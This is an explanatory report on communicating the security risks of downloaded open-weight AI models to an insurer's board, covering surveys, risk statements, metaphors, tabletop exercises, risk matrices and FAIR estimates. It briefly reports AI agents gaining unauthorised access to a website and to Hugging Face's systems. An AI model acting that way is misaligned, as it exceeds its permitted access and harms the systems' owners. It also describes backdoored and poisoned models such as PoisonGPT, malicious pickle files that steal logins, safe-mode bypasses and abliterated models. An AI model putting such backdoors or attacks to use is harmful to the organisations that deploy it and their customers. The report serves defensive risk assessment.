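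Participants rated how comfortable they would feel using each of four short programs for loading a shared model, from 1 to 10. Two used Keras and differed only in a setting called "safe_mode". The other two used PyTorch, with a setting called "weights_only" that restricts what the file can do.

| | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe_mode": average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Keras: people worried about hidden code running | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
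| PyTorch "weights_only": average comfort | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| PyTorch: people worried about hidden code running | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

With safe mode on, only four of the nine cybersecurity specialists were still worried about hidden code. The name may be part of the reason, since "safe mode" sounds more like a promise than "weights only" does. But the PyTorch example also required users to get the model's program code separately, which some may have seen as a new risk. Separately, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

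Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings block known attacks and scanners do catch malware. But the same researchers had found ways around safe mode, since fixed, and Hugging Face had labelled two of their malicious files "Safe". The survey was small and doesn't represent all developers, and nobody knows the correct comfort score. But the drop from 44 worried people to 8 is too large to be chance, and suggests that experienced users rely heavily on a reassuring setting.

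Siddiq and colleagues looked for developers' misunderstandings by searching GitHub, Hugging Face and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow for discussions of "trust_remote_code" and "trust_repo", the two settings that let a model's own code run. Two of the researchers removed irrelevant results, leaving 612 discussions. They agreed only moderately on what was relevant (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a more senior colleague settled the differences.

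Turning on the setting lets a stranger's program run on the user's computer, but many users thought it only let the software read descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model, which prevents unexpected changes later but doesn't make the code safe. Some developers understood the risk and refused to use the setting, or edited the model's files by hand to avoid it.

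About 85% of the discussions were problem reports or proposed software changes on GitHub. People whose models load without trouble have little reason to post there, so the study shows that people who work with these settings make these mistakes, but not how common each mistake is among developers generally.

At the insurer, the data scientist might tell the committee that Hugging Face has scanned the model and that safe mode is on. The CISO might then say that the model could still run hidden code. Both may be right, but the directors hear two experts contradicting each other, and the data scientist is offering to save £300,000.

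### Who gains from the warning?

Directors who can't check a claim have to consider who is making it. A chief executive in the "dark art" study described judging on the fly whether somebody was "bullshitting". The CISO might want a larger budget, and the data scientist wants the project to go ahead. Much of what either tells the committee about open-weight models will also come from companies with products to sell.

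Two executives warned about rival models at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026. Guillaume Princen, who leads Anthropic's sales outside the US, said open models carry more risk "by definition", but also admitted "I can't talk for open models." Bergen and Mackenzie note in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that cheaper open-weight models were putting pressure on Anthropic as it prepared to list its shares. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told businesses to consider the "safety and security elements" of Chinese models and favoured Western ones for cybersecurity, an area where OpenAI hopes to earn more.

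Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, published a reply to Friar that cites Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance. The article argues that a model's security depends more on how an organisation deploys the model, isolates data and controls access than on where the developer is based. It also points out that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian public website in June, and that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Xiang said that Friar's remarks served OpenAI's commercial interests. The reply also serves the commercial interests of Chinese developers, but a committee can check the incidents for itself.

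On 24 July, 25 organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could also increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI lab to decline. In October, OpenAI warned businesses about Chinese models. That warning is compatible with the letter, which was about American leadership in AI, but OpenAI could benefit from both.

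The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is more balanced than a slogan taken from it would be. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. It then argues that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see.

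Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a reply published by the company that it had never called for a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

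Amodei's primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US has, and the post calls open weights irrelevant to that danger. Open weights matter more to a secondary concern, which includes the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but the post says that legitimate US businesses are unlikely to misuse them. The insurer's committee is instead asking whether running this particular model could harm the insurer and its customers. A CISO who quotes Anthropic on the dangers of open weights, or a data scientist who quotes the letter on their benefits, may not be answering that question.

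Security companies can profit from both sides of the argument. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Zscaler. As more organisations run their own models, the market grows for products that find, scan and protect them, and warnings about those models help to sell the products. A vendor therefore has little reason to mention that most of what its scanner flags may be harmless, though this doesn't make the warnings false.

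| Claim | What those making it gain | What a committee's advisers can check | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: open-weight models carry more risk | Sales of hosted models | The developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy | Whether businesses that run them suffer more incidents |
| OpenAI: prefer Western models for cybersecurity | Sales of hosted models and security services | How specific models perform on the same security tests | Whether country of origin adds risk that tests miss |
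| Global Times: deployment matters more than origin | Customers for Chinese developers | OpenAI's incidents; the access and network limits on the insurer's own server | Whether any developer has hidden a backdoor |
| Letter's signatories: openness can improve security | Sales of chips, cloud services and software; cheaper models for their own use | Cases such as Hugging Face's use of a local model to investigate its July break-in | Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers |
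| Security vendors: unvetted models are dangerous | Sales of scanners and monitoring | Named malicious files; a scanner's error rates in independent tests | How many organisations have suffered losses |

Almost everyone a committee could listen to has a stake in its decision, so it can't ignore them all. HiddenLayer had an obvious commercial reason to publicise the Open-OSS malware, but it named the repository and published enough detail for others to examine the evidence. The insurer's directors can reasonably give that warning more weight than a vendor's count of "unsafe" models with no named examples, even though both come from companies that sell protection.

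## Which comparisons and demonstrations help a non-specialist understand?

A plain statement of what could happen to the company probably helps most. Comparisons are easy to remember, but each covers only part of the risk, and in experiments they have often failed to improve understanding. A demonstration lets directors see an attack, though it can make a rare event look common.

### Cause, event, consequence

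The CISO's jargon-filled warning about the claims model is a good one to rewrite:

> The claims model contains pickle files and requires trust_remote_code.

Hillson (2000), in *Project risks*, recommends describing a risk in three parts: a fact that is already true, an uncertain event that it might lead to, and the effect that event would have on the organisation's objectives. The CISO could rewrite the line like this:

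> We have not identified the publisher of the claims model, and its files can run programs on our server. One of those programs might steal the logins saved there. The thief could then read customers' claims records, and we would have to suspend claims handling, replace every login and perhaps notify customers and the regulator.

The first sentence combines two technical findings, because pickle files and the trust_remote_code setting both let a stranger's program run. The engineer who has to fix them still needs the technical names, which can go in an appendix. The sentence also says that the publisher is unknown, which is much of the reason to worry. Some well-known developers publish pickle files too, and a committee would reasonably worry less about those.

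Directors can tell from the word "might" in the second sentence that the theft is possible but hasn't happened. Hillson suggests checking the verbs, with "is" or "has" for facts, "may" or "could" for uncertain events, and "would" for effects. The third sentence replaces the technical flaw with things the directors are responsible for, such as customers' records and claims handling.

Hillson warns against calling the cause a risk. If "the model contains pickle files" goes into the insurer's list of risks, its probability is 100%, so it may rank above events that are less certain but much more harmful. Calling the effect a risk is also a problem, because "loss of customer data" doesn't show what to fix. With the cause, risk and effect all written out, the insurer can look for a control for each one. It could get the same model in safetensors format without custom code, keep saved logins off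 the server, or limit which records those logins can open.

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends much the same content and gives the example of builders who take a company's financial systems offline by cutting an unprotected cable. It also recommends using the same elements in every risk description. A committee can then compare the risk from the claims model with that of a flood or a failed supplier without learning a new format for each.

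The order is less important. ISACA's *Writing Good Risk Statements* puts the event first, then the cause and the consequence, and suggests splitting the statement into two sentences if one would be too long. Directors who skim may prefer this version.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Flaw in How Risks Are Framed* objects that no event has only one cause or one consequence. That is true of the claims model, since a thief would also need the server to have access to valuable data. But a paper that lists every cause becomes unreadable. A reasonable compromise is to write a separate statement for each event that needs different controls. A backdoor, for example, needs its own:

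> Someone we cannot identify modified the model before we downloaded it. It might approve certain fraudulent claims that a handler would have queried. We would pay those claims and might not notice for months.

The CISO should add that the evidence for this one comes only from laboratories. Each statement also needs an estimate of how likely the event is.

### Five common comparisons

People who explain AI models to the public often compare them with something familiar. *Metaphors considered harmful?* (Demjaha, Spring and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple check for such comparisons, adapted from earlier work on telephone systems. It involves listing what the comparison conveys correctly, what it leaves out, and what it falsely implies. False implications are probably the most dangerous for a committee, because directors may ask for a remedy that doesn't work.

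People think twice before **opening an unknown email attachment** but may not hesitate to load a model, as Help Net Security's *When loading a model means loading an attacker* points out. The comparison works well for malicious files, because opening either one can be enough to run an attacker's program. It doesn't fit a backdoor, which can sit in a file that opens safely and do nothing for months. It also suggests a stranger sending something uninvited, whereas the employee goes looking for the model and finds a page with thousands of downloads. Finally, it wrongly suggests that people can relax if a scan of the file finds nothing.

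**Installing unapproved software.** The same article mentions downloading "a random app". This comparison covers more of the problem, including missing updates, unclear licences and software the IT department doesn't know about. But unlike most apps, a model may follow instructions in the documents it opens, such as those a fraudster has hidden in a claim form. Directors may also think of a phone's app store and ask staff to use only well-known hubs. That would not have helped with the Open-OSS malware, which was on Hugging Face.

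In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how customers interact with the helper, and others let you take it home and "do whatever you want with" it. The comparison suits the point Cappos was explaining, the loss of safeguards. CBS News notes that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their refusals.

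Cappos also said that an open-weight model's safeguards "are gone", which slightly overstates the problem, because a downloaded model keeps its trained refusals until someone weakens them. For the insurer, the comparison's larger fault is that it makes the user sound like the danger. The claims team isn't trying to misuse its model and needs to know who altered it before it arrived. The obvious remedy is to have staff supervise the helper by checking the model's answers, but this catches only some bad decisions and can't catch a program that ran when the file opened.

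**A rented car and one you own**
Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, compares using a closed model to renting a car without being allowed to examine the engine. By extension, an organisation that runs an open-weight model owns the car. This helps explain who does the maintenance and who pays when something breaks, which directors easily miss when they see only the saving. But nobody can reliably find a fault by inspecting billions of weights, as a mechanic can with an engine. A car owner also has a seller to complain to and receives recall notices, unlike an organisation running an unvetted open-weight model. The comparison can therefore mislead directors into thinking that an annual inspection and a certificate would be enough.

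In Computer Weekly's *The hidden security risks of open source AI*, Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, which sells software supply chain security, writes that checking ordinary software is like reading a blueprint, "intricate, but knowable", whereas AI models are black boxes. This comparison explains why some doubt remains even after careful vetting. However, it overstates how well people understand ordinary software, which often contains flaws that nobody notices for years. It also applies equally to hosted models, so it gives the committee no reason to prefer one. A director might respond by demanding that the developer publish the training data, but Fox says that such data is often too large to audit. The term could also confuse people at a British car insurer, where a "black box" is the device that records how a customer drives.

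None of the five describes a backdoor well. An insurer could instead compare the model to a claims handler who processes thousands of claims correctly but always approves those from a particular friend. Reviewing a sample of the handler's work would probably miss this, just as testing the model on old claims would. The comparison wrongly implies that the model has a motive, and might lead directors to ask for something like a background check, which is hard to do on an anonymous publisher. But insurers also limit how much any one handler can approve alone, and that control would work on a model too. Nobody has tested whether this comparison helps, so the CISO should try it on a colleague from outside security first.

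### What experiments found about comparisons

Demjaha and colleagues studied end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. They developed three short comparisons from explanations users gave in 98 interviews, then tested them alongside two descriptions already used by messaging apps in a survey with 211 responses. None of the five improved people's understanding. Some replaced a correct belief with a wrong one, and the industry's descriptions did this more than the comparisons based on users' language. All five were short, so a longer explanation might do better.

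Brase, Vasserman and Hsu (2017), in *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, gave 274 students a problem about warnings that are sometimes wrong. In the cybersecurity version, 2 of every 100 websites were unsafe. Both triggered a warning, but 8 of the 98 safe sites did too. A site with a warning therefore had a 2 in 10 chance of being unsafe. Other students got the same numbers in a story about coughing and illness, dark streets and assault, or suspicious card activity and fraud.

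Students did best overall with the plain cybersecurity version, so the three versions based on familiar stories did not appear to help them reason about cybersecurity. They did significantly worse with the assault version. Changing how the numbers were written had a much larger effect. Only 7.4% of students got the right answer from percentages, compared with 21.7% from counts such as "2 out of 100".

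Students who read the fraud story were more inclined to heed the warning, and those who read the illness story were more inclined to ignore it. This supports crime comparisons less than it seems to, because the researchers asked each student about the situation in their own story. The result may only mean that people take a fraud alert more seriously than a cough.

A comparison can also influence which solution people choose. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* describes experiments in which people read about crime in a city. When the text called crime a "beast", 42% ranked an enforcement measure as the best response, compared with 31% when it called crime a "virus". The analysis covered 939 people in three experiments, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The words used for a suspicious model may influence directors in a similar way. Calling it "infected"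 suggests scanning it, while calling it a "sleeper agent" suggests banning models from a hostile country, and neither measure would do much about a backdoor planted by an unknown hobbyist.

Comparing the likelihood of a risk with that of an everyday danger may not help people understand it, and can sound dismissive. In *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, a focus-group study in health care, some doctors liked to compare a rare complication with being hit by a bus. Others worried that this belittled patients' fears, and patients did not find such comparisons useful. Directors are a very different audience, but a data scientist who tells them that an attack is less likely than a lightning strike may sound dismissive too.

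The most encouraging results come from plain explanations without comparisons. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, ran two surveys with 966 people in total about trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data secret from the rest of the machine. They tested explanations in technical or everyday language, with or without a specific threat that the technology prevents. Explanations that used everyday language and named a threat helped most.

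People generally answered questions correctly when the text had given them the information, but struggled when they had to work something out from it. A board paper should therefore spell out the conclusions directors need to reach. An engineer who reads that the model is in safetensors format knows it could still contain a backdoor, but a director probably won't unless the paper includes that too.

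Better understanding had little effect on survey participants' willingness to use the technology. That matters less to a committee than to someone selling the technology, since directors who understand a risk may reasonably accept it. None of these experiments involved directors or open-weight models, so they are better evidence against relying on a clever comparison than for any particular wording.

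### A harmless staged attack

The insurer's security team could safely show the committee a malicious file at work. On an isolated laptop with invented data, a colleague loads what looks like an ordinary claims model. The model correctly answers a question about a claim while an invented customer's name and policy number appear on a second screen, which represents the attacker's computer. Directors can see that data can be stolen even when the model seems to work normally.

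The colleague should then repeat the demonstration with a control in place, such as blocking the laptop's connections to unapproved addresses, so that the second screen stays blank. Directors then see what their money would buy, not only the harm it could prevent. The CISO should still explain that one control won't stop every attack.

Showing a backdoor takes a little longer. The presenter gives an altered model the same invented claim twice, adding a harmless-looking phrase the second time, and the model changes its decision from "query" to "approve". The presenter could first let directors try to find the trigger themselves, and after a few minutes of failed guesses they will probably understand why testing on old claims isn't enough.

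### PoisonGPT

Mithril Security gave one of the earliest public demonstrations of a tampered open-weight model in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. The altered model otherwise behaved much like the original. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

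This is a very good demonstration for non-specialists. Everyone in the room knows the right answer, so nobody needs an expert to point out the fault, and the missing letter is easy to overlook even on a large screen.

The evidence behind it is more modest. Huynh and Hardouin found that the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a standard test of recognising hateful text. A false answer about the moon would hardly affect that score. The result does show that passing a general safety test is weak evidence that a model has no hidden change. But the model needed no secret trigger to give its false answer, so a tester who happened to ask the question would have caught it.

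Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) calls PoisonGPT partly a "promotional stunt". Mithril's blog post about it also advertises the company's own product for proving where a model came from. People downloaded the altered model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's rules on deceptive content. The model's page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't mention that the model gave a false answer. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered and that it was unlikely anyone had used it in a live product.

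Hugging Face called Mithril's framing of PoisonGPT an advertisement but agreed that checks on a model can miss important behaviour. A presenter can still use PoisonGPT as a clear example of what is possible, but should mention that it has no known victims.

### Fear and vividness

A staged attack may frighten people, and that can be useful. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 127 papers on frightening messages, with about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do to avoid the danger.

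Researchers disagree about what happens when there is no such action. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that people reacted most defensively, for example by denying the problem, when they felt strong fear and little ability to respond. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear clearly backfired. Both results support giving the committee something practical to do, like blocking the connection in the staged attack.

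The evidence from cybersecurity is less consistent. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies*, reviewed 97 publications, mostly about ordinary users. They concluded that people need awareness of a risk without anxiety about it, and advice they can act on. But one study they cite found that more anxious people were more likely to act against a threat, while another, on phishing, found that people's views of how serious the consequences were did not predict their behaviour.

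Much of this research also has a different aim from a board paper. An anti-smoking campaign succeeds if more people stop smoking, but the insurer's committee has to weigh a possible loss against £300,000 a year. A message that reliably pushes it towards refusal could lead to a worse decision. So a CISO should judge a presentation by whether directors can describe the risk accurately afterwards, even if they then approve the project.

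A vivid demonstration can distort directors' view of how likely an attack is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and directors who have just watched a model steal data have one in mind. The demonstration also works every time because the security team built it to work. Before and after the demonstration, the presenter should give the rough count of one malicious model in 8,000 on Hugging Face and explain its limits.

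The same caution applies to reassuring demonstrations. If the data scientist shows the committee a hundred claims that the model handled perfectly, directors may remember those and underestimate the risk of a backdoor.

### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people work through an invented incident in their real roles, without touching a live system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both publish free materials for these exercises.

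CISA's (2024) template on attacks through a supplier takes three hours, including two hour-long discussions and a 20-minute closing review. The scenario starts with attacks on other companies' IT providers. The organisation then hires a new provider and installs its software, and six months later staff can't log in. CISA tells facilitators to expect differing views and avoid blame, and assures participants that there are no trick questions.

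A risk committee needs to practise its own decisions, so in the insurer's exercise the directors should be the players and the security staff should mostly answer their questions. CISA suggests that senior leaders may attend as observers, which makes sense when the exercise rehearses a technical response.

Other formats vary in size and length. CISA's first exercise on an AI security incident brought together more than 50 AI experts for four hours. The board simulation in the *CR4B Step by Step Guide* takes 10–25 people from one organisation through four scenarios in about half a day. Cyber Exchange's *Exercise in a Box (Cyber Threat Response)* lists the NCSC's ready-made scenarios, of which the compromise of third-party software seems closest to a downloaded model. Discussions in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Exercise in a Box* last from 30 minutes to two hours, so half an hour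 is short but workable.

### A 30-minute exercise on stolen logins

The insurer's version could draw on the Open-OSS attack of May 2026, in which a fake OpenAI model stole saved passwords. The risk committee, the head of claims, the finance director and the CISO take part. Someone outside the security team leads the discussion, and another person takes notes.

| Minutes | What the facilitator tells the group | What the group must decide |
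|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | This is a plausible case, not a typical one. Nobody is looking for someone to blame. | Who is playing which role |
| 3–10 | Last Thursday an employee in claims downloaded a model and ran a program from its page. This morning a security company reported that the page was fake and the program steals passwords. The laptop held logins for email and the claims database. | Whether to shut the claims database now, before anyone knows if a thief has used the logins, and who can order it |
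| 10–17 | On Saturday someone used the employee's login from an unfamiliar location. The logs don't show which records that person read. | Whether to report a data breach today or wait for better evidence, and who tells customers |
| 17–23 | The claims team's existing model is working normally. A search has found five other downloaded models in three departments. | Whether to switch off every local model, only the unchecked ones, or none |
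| 23–30 | The exercise is over. | Which decisions nobody had the authority or information to make, who will fix that, and by when |

The first decision is hard because either choice could be wrong. Shutting down the database stops payments to customers, perhaps over a false alarm, while leaving it open may give a thief several more hours. Participants may well discover that the only person who can order a shutdown is on a plane, or that the CISO and the head of claims each thought the other could do it. The insurer can fix either problem that same week at almost no cost.

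The question about reporting introduces the 72-hour legal deadline. A director who wants to wait for certainty may not realise that the 72 hours could already have started, or that the company can report what it knows and add details later. The missing log entries also show why logging is worth paying for, without a technical explanation.

By the third decision, some directors will want to switch everything off. The facilitator should ask what that would achieve, since the thief got in through a program on a laptop, not through the existing claims model. The head of claims can then explain what the company would lose in a shutdown. If nobody can say which of the five other models has access to customer data, that is a more urgent problem than the models themselves.

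Under CISA's rules, decisions in an exercise don't set a precedent. The insurer should follow this strictly and make its real decision on the claims model at another meeting, because directors who have just spent half an hour imagining a theft are poorly placed to judge how likely one is.

### Do exercises work?

There is little measured evidence that tabletop exercises help non-specialists understand risk. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) surveyed academic publications on these exercises and found that most covered exercises whose organisers did not systematically collect data on what participants learned. Executives have been studied even less. In *Scenario-Driven Assessment of Cyber Risk Perception at the Security Executive Level*, Parkin, Kuhn and Shaikh set out to develop a repeatable exercise for executives and described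 the perception of cyber risk at the top of organisations as a "much under-researched area".

The insurer can at least measure the results of its own exercise. NCSC's *Cyber exercise creation* advises agreeing on metrics before writing the scenario. The note-taker could ask each director privately, before the exercise and again a month later, who can shut down the claims database and how soon the company must report a breach. These questions have right answers, so any improvement is easy to see, but results from a group this small can't prove that the exercise caused it.

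The CISO could also ask each director, before and after the exercise, how likely they think such a theft is in the coming year. The exercise contains no information about likelihood, so if most of the estimates go up sharply, it has probably frightened people more than it has informed them. The CISO should then repeat the actual estimate before the committee makes its real decision.

### Accounts from people who have done it

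Very few practitioners seem to have published accounts of briefing their managers about a downloaded model. Most of what they write is advice. Fox, for instance, tells companies to find out which models they use, scan them and record where they came from, but doesn't describe a meeting where managers heard this and decided what to do.

The closest first-hand accounts are about cybersecurity in general. They include Mark Weatherford's story of a CISO who lost a board's confidence, and the CISO in Da Silva and Jensen's interviews whose simulated attacks made executives panic. Such briefings aren't necessarily rare, since board discussions are usually confidential and a CISO who described one might reveal the employer's weaknesses. But because there are so few accounts, advice on how to give a briefing, including the staged attack and the exercise above, relies mostly on research with other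 audiences. A CISO can partly make up for this by asking a director, at the end of the briefing, to explain the risk in their own words.

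## Can the risk be put into numbers?

The insurer can roughly estimate how often a serious compromise might happen and what it might cost, then compare the result with the board's limit. The yearly chance will be an informed guess, because nobody has the data to measure it. Calling the risk "unlikely" or "amber" involves the same guess but hides it from the people who have to decide.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

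If the CISO writes that a serious compromise of the claims model is "unlikely", one director may take this to mean a 1 in 3 chance and another 1 in 100, and neither will notice that they disagree. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) calls this an "illusion of communication".

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gives its probability words official meanings, such as below 33% for "unlikely" and below 10% for "very unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, another could look up the official meanings at any time, and two more groups saw a range of numbers beside each probability word.

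Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, including those who could look up the meanings, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With numbers beside the words, the medians fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The share of estimates outside the official ranges fell only from 53% to 41%. Half the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained an awkward double negative, which may have pushed the estimates up.

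A later study had almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's words as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped again. Budescu recommends always giving a numerical range with the word.

Experts also disagree about what these words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Official scales differ too. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that US intelligence guidelines define "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and that readers often ignore such guidelines. A glossary at the back of the insurer's board papers would therefore probably do little good.

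Words are also too imprecise for the insurer, whose limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing over £5 million in a year. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it includes both a 1 in 400 chance, which breaches the limit, and a 1 in 2,000 chance, which doesn't.

### Red, amber and green

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each risk goes in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how seriously to take it. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the more serious colour.

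Suppose the insurer's matrix counts a yearly chance of 5% or more as high, and a loss of £1 million or more as high. A risk is green if neither is high, amber if one is, and red if both are. The two risks below are invented.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Average yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using a supplier's email account | 6% | £100,000 | £6,000 | Amber |
| Theft of claims records | 4% | £900,000 | £36,000 | Green |

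The theft is slightly less likely but would cost nine times as much, so its average cost is six times higher. A committee that ranks the two risks by colour would still deal with the fraud first.

Moving the boundaries between a risk matrix's cells only changes which risks come out in the wrong order. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same average loss lie along a curve on a graph of likelihood against impact. The cells have straight edges, so no arrangement of them can follow that curve.

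Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. If frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can do worse than guessing. This pattern is common in business because companies work hard to prevent their most expensive accidents.

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that a red risk is always larger than a green one and a small change never turns green straight into red. On a three-by-three grid, only one scheme meets all of Cox's conditions. It makes the lowest likelihood row and the lowest impact column green, the corner where both are highest red, and the other cells amber. A risk in the lowest likelihood row is therefore green however large the loss. If the designer splits likelihood into equal thirds, that row runs up to 33%, and the claims model would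 be green whether or not anyone had vetted it.

Many organisations don't follow these rules. An analysis of published oil-industry papers, summarised in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

People who defend matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values them because they give quick results in a workshop and present data concisely, but he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were generally rarer, which is the pattern Cox warned about, but every risk the matrix rated medium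 was still larger than every risk it rated low, although risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers produced a wrong ranking only after adding invented infections that fitted the same trend. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. That seems a fair use for one at the insurer, where it could help the committee choose which ten risks to discuss but could not show whether the claims model is within the limit.

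*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered questions about flood risks. In the first, people given a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions right, and people given a short paragraph of text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance.

The second experiment replaced the usual scale labels of 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to show that each step meant a risk five times as likely or as severe as the one before. With the new labels, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. An insurer that wants to keep its matrix could make this change in an afternoon.

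The insurer might also drop the colours from its risk matrix. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet about this research, reports that people in other studies preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most prone to this. At the insurer, a project that turns an amber risk green could win funding over one that reduces a larger risk but leaves it amber.

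### How FAIR works

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is one of the most widely used methods for estimating cyber risk in financial terms. The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes it.

The analyst first describes one specific loss. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists what the description should include: who bears the loss, what is at stake, who or what threatens it, what they do, and the loss that follows. For the insurer, the description might be that a criminal uses a malicious file to get into the model's server and steals claims records.

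The analyst next estimates the frequency, which is how many times a year the loss is likely to happen. They can estimate it directly or multiply the number of attempts per year by the share that succeed. If there is one attempt every four years and one in five succeeds, there is about a 5% chance of a loss each year. The Open Group advises splitting the estimate only if a proposed control would change one of the parts or if the decision-maker asks.

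The analyst then estimates the size of the loss, including direct costs, such as investigation and lost business, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as compensation claims and fines. Each estimate is a range.

A computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which means working out the result many times with random inputs. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes the general method. For the claims model it would go like this:

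1. The computer picks a random number to decide whether a compromise happens in an imaginary year. With a 5% chance, it happens in about five years out of every hundred.
2. If nothing happens, the loss for that year is zero. Otherwise the computer draws a loss at random from the range, with moderate losses coming up more often than very large ones.
3. It records the loss and starts another imaginary year, and repeats this many thousands of times.
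4. The average over all the years is the expected yearly loss. The share of years with a loss above £5 million is the figure to compare with the board's limit.

Estimating the chance of a rare loss requires simulating many years. If the true chance is 1 in 2,000 a year, a simulation of 10,000 years should contain about five such losses, but could easily contain two or nine by luck. An ordinary computer can simulate a million years in a few seconds.

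A computer simulation adds no evidence about the real world, however many years it covers. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) ran 10,000 rounds of a FAIR simulation fitted to the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. The simulation gives an average yearly loss of $92.58 million, with a 5% chance of more than $122.03 million. Both figures rest on the analysts' assumptions and one well-known attack, so they are less precise than their decimals suggest.

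### The insurer's calculation

Every input in this calculation is invented to show the method.

- Without vetting, the claims model has a 5% chance a year of a serious compromise.
- Vetting costs £40,000 a year and reduces the chance to 1%.
- A compromise has a 90% chance of costing between £0.2 million and £5 million, a 5% chance of costing less, and a 5% chance of costing more.

The loss follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for amounts that can't be negative and are occasionally very large. Its median is £1 million, five times the bottom of the range and a fifth of the top. The mean is about £1.61 million, because a few very large losses raise it. To calculate the mean, the analyst divides the natural logarithm of 5 by 1.645, which gives 0.978, and multiplies the median by e^(0.978²/2).

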